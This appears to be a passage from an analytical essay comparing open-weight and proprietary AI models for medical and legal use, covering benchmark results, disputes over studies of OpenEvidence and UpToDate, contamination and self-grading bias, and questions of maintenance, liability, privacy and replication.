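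Open collections also go out of date. Meditron's original developers had gathered the guidelines by 2023, and the new model came out in May 2026. A hospital could give the model current guidelines through a search tool, but someone would have to keep the index up to date.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In medicine, the gap between open-weight and closed models seems to depend on the task. *Medmarks* compared 61 models and scored them by how often they beat one another. On questions with checkable answers, the best closed model scored 0.66 and the best open-weight model scored 0.62. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.64. The open-weight Baichuan-M3 scored 0.57, which put it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

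The medical models usually outperformed general models of the same kind. But the open-weight models sometimes used up to five times as many tokens as the closed ones, so higher computing costs could offset some of what a hospital saved on licence fees. All of these models are now old.

More recently, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 tasks in Chinese, ranging from multiple-choice questions about guidelines to real laboratory reports. An answer earned points for meeting physicians' criteria but scored zero if it contained a serious safety error.

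| System | Overall | Cases with a stated question | Real laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (closed, medical) | 0.563 | 0.658 | 0.374 |
| OpenEvidence (closed, medical) | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| Kimi-K3 (open-weight, general) | 0.446 | 0.442 | 0.345 |

Kimi-K3 came third overall, almost level with OpenEvidence and ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was a little unfair to OpenEvidence, because the researchers used it through its website in May, before Kimi-K3's weights came out in late July. OpenEvidence still did best on the laboratory reports, which are closer to a doctor's work than a neatly written case is.

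The ranking also depends on whose guidelines the scoring uses. Many criteria required an answer to cite its source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the prompts didn't ask for sources. An answer that reached the right conclusion from international guidance could therefore lose points. On the laboratory reports, the systems earned 36.6 per cent of the points for applying a rule to the patient but 16.5 per cent of those for stating the rule and its source. The test might suit a Chinese hospital, but a hospital in Nairobi should be cautious about using it to choose a model.

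These results cover models with open weights, and the Apertus scores suggest that a developer who also insists on open data currently gives up more performance. There is less evidence on law. In the Thai test of legal questions, the best open-weight model scored well below the best proprietary one even when both had the relevant statutes.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

The best-known comparison of specialised and general medical AI, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, included only proprietary systems, so it provides no evidence about openness. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the assistant for the UpToDate reference work, against three general models.

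An early version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only two public tests. MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench uses OpenAI's conversations and rubrics. An OpenAI model was the only grader on HealthBench, and another OpenAI model came first. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer called this circular and complained that no physician had judged the answers blind.

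Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding 100 real questions that clinicians had asked NYU's internal version of GPT. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians scored each answer. The first two columns below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the last comes from the *Peer Review File*.

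| System | 500 MedQA questions | 500 HealthBench items | 100 real questions (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The MedQA scores are weak evidence against the clinical tools. Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500, and the questions may have been in the general models' training data. The HealthBench gap is larger, but the three graders in the final study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same models that were competing. A model may give higher scores to answers written in its own style.

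The real questions are the best evidence, because no system could have trained on them and the judges were human. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Google's AI Overview, the free summary above search results, scored 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools. But no system produced significantly more harmful content or hallucinations than the others. OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity, so part of its problem was unclear writing. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not involved in the study and thought the general models' fluency would give them an advantage with the physicians.

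### The vendors' objections

OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology. The company said the researchers had asked for access through an API, which lets software send questions automatically, so that they could build a competing product. OpenEvidence refused, and it suggested that the refusal led to the paper. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as its institution and the journal required.

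If the researchers did plan a competing product, readers would have good reason to want to know. Such a plan wouldn't easily explain the physicians' scores, since the physicians didn't know which answers came from OpenEvidence. But it could have affected which questions the researchers chose, and outsiders can't check this properly because the team published only a sample of the 100 questions. UpToDate made a similar complaint about the sample, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers.

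OpenEvidence also objected that the general models had probably trained on the public test questions, which Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, lists first among the company's criticisms. The reviewers had raised the same problem before publication, and it is a good reason to ignore small differences on MedQA. But Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that the company's new Darwin model got a perfect score on MedQA in September. If contamination makes other companies' scores hard to trust, it makes this one hard to trust too.

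### A second study with the opposite result

Within weeks of the *Nature Medicine* paper, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. The 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them.

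Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, which probably lowered its score, because physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. On questions from HealthBench, OpenEvidence still led, but its accuracy score fell to +14.1.

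OpenEvidence helped run this study. It emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2 per cent of those it contacted finished, and they may have differed from the rest, although physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, by a smaller margin. The company's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. This lead is hard to interpret because the physicians in the main comparison saw the answers without their citations.

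Feng and colleagues had no affiliation with the company. They published the questions, answers and ratings, and in that respect other researchers can check their work more easily than the *Nature Medicine* study.

Both results could be right, because each study may have tested the systems on the kind of question its winner handles best. The NYU questions came from people who had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and the other set came from people who had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors probably learn which tool suits which question. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

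Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'. This supports the reviewer's worry about the HealthBench grading in the *Nature Medicine* study, though these were newer versions of two of the three models.

### Does closed data buy better answers?

Neither study can show whether the licensed journals explain OpenEvidence's win, because OpenEvidence also differs from Claude in its base model, search software, instructions and writing style. In the second study, the general models could also search the web. OpenEvidence could have won because its engineers know what doctors like to read.

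The *Nature Medicine* results show that a closed collection isn't enough to make a product the best. Physicians write and edit UpToDate, yet its assistant scored lowest on all three tests. Oermann has questioned the sales pitch that retrieving good content must improve answers, asking "does it really?" in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026).

The legal evidence is similar. In the Vals AI test, the legal products were as accurate as ChatGPT on average but had somewhat better sources. In the test on unemployment insurance, Stanford's tool beat those of Westlaw and LexisNexis. That test covered statutes, which anyone can read, so good search software could make up for the lack of a private archive.

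Closed data should help most when it has no public substitute, as with dosing details that a free abstract leaves out or an editor's warning that a court has overruled a case. It probably adds very little when a public guideline answers the question in one sentence.

OpenEvidence could test this by running the same model and search software with three different indexes. One would hold only abstracts, another would add the articles that anyone may reuse, and a third would add the licensed journals. Specialists would compare the answers without knowing which index had produced them. If the licensed journals helped only with rare diseases, for example, hospitals would know what benefit came with the extra restrictions. The company could run the test without showing anyone the journals' text.

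### Who maintains the model, and who can correct it?

The best argument for proprietary products is that a company maintains them. New court decisions and drug warnings appear every day, and volunteers can't be expected to read them all. Subscriptions pay Westlaw's editors and UpToDate's physicians to do it. A company can also replace a faulty model for all its customers overnight, whereas nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

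Customers of proprietary models also get a company they can hold to a contract. A hospital that assembles a system from free parts may have nobody to sue if the system goes wrong. The EU's new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable, so the hospital could buy an open model from a firm that maintains and supports it.

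Privacy concerns can favour either proprietary or open models. Some useful training data, such as clinical notes, shouldn't become public, so not every medical model should have to use fully open data. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a vendor. It does have to protect those computers, which a small clinic may do less well than a large company.

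The case for open models is strongest when users need to change something. The clinicians who worked on MeditronFO could rewrite an instruction that didn't suit poor countries, and anyone who disagrees with their version can change it again. OpenEvidence is working with Rwandan clinicians to adapt its service, but the company decides which of their suggestions to adopt. A Kenyan hospital could fine-tune a model on local practice with only open weights, but it would probably need the training data to find out why the model kept omitting malaria.

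Replication also matters more in law and medicine than in most uses of AI. If a court relies on a model to sort claims, the losing party may want an expert to run the same version on the same documents a year later. The expert can do that if the model's weights are open and someone saved a copy. The vendor of a closed model may have replaced it by then, and may not have kept the old version running even if it is willing to help.

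A hospital or court could combine the two approaches by running an open-weight model on its own computers and paying a publisher for a search service with current, edited text. The publisher would keep its archive, and the institution could test and correct the model itself. This would work best if the contract let the institution keep a record of the passages behind each answer. Otherwise, it might be unable to check its old decisions after the subscription ended.
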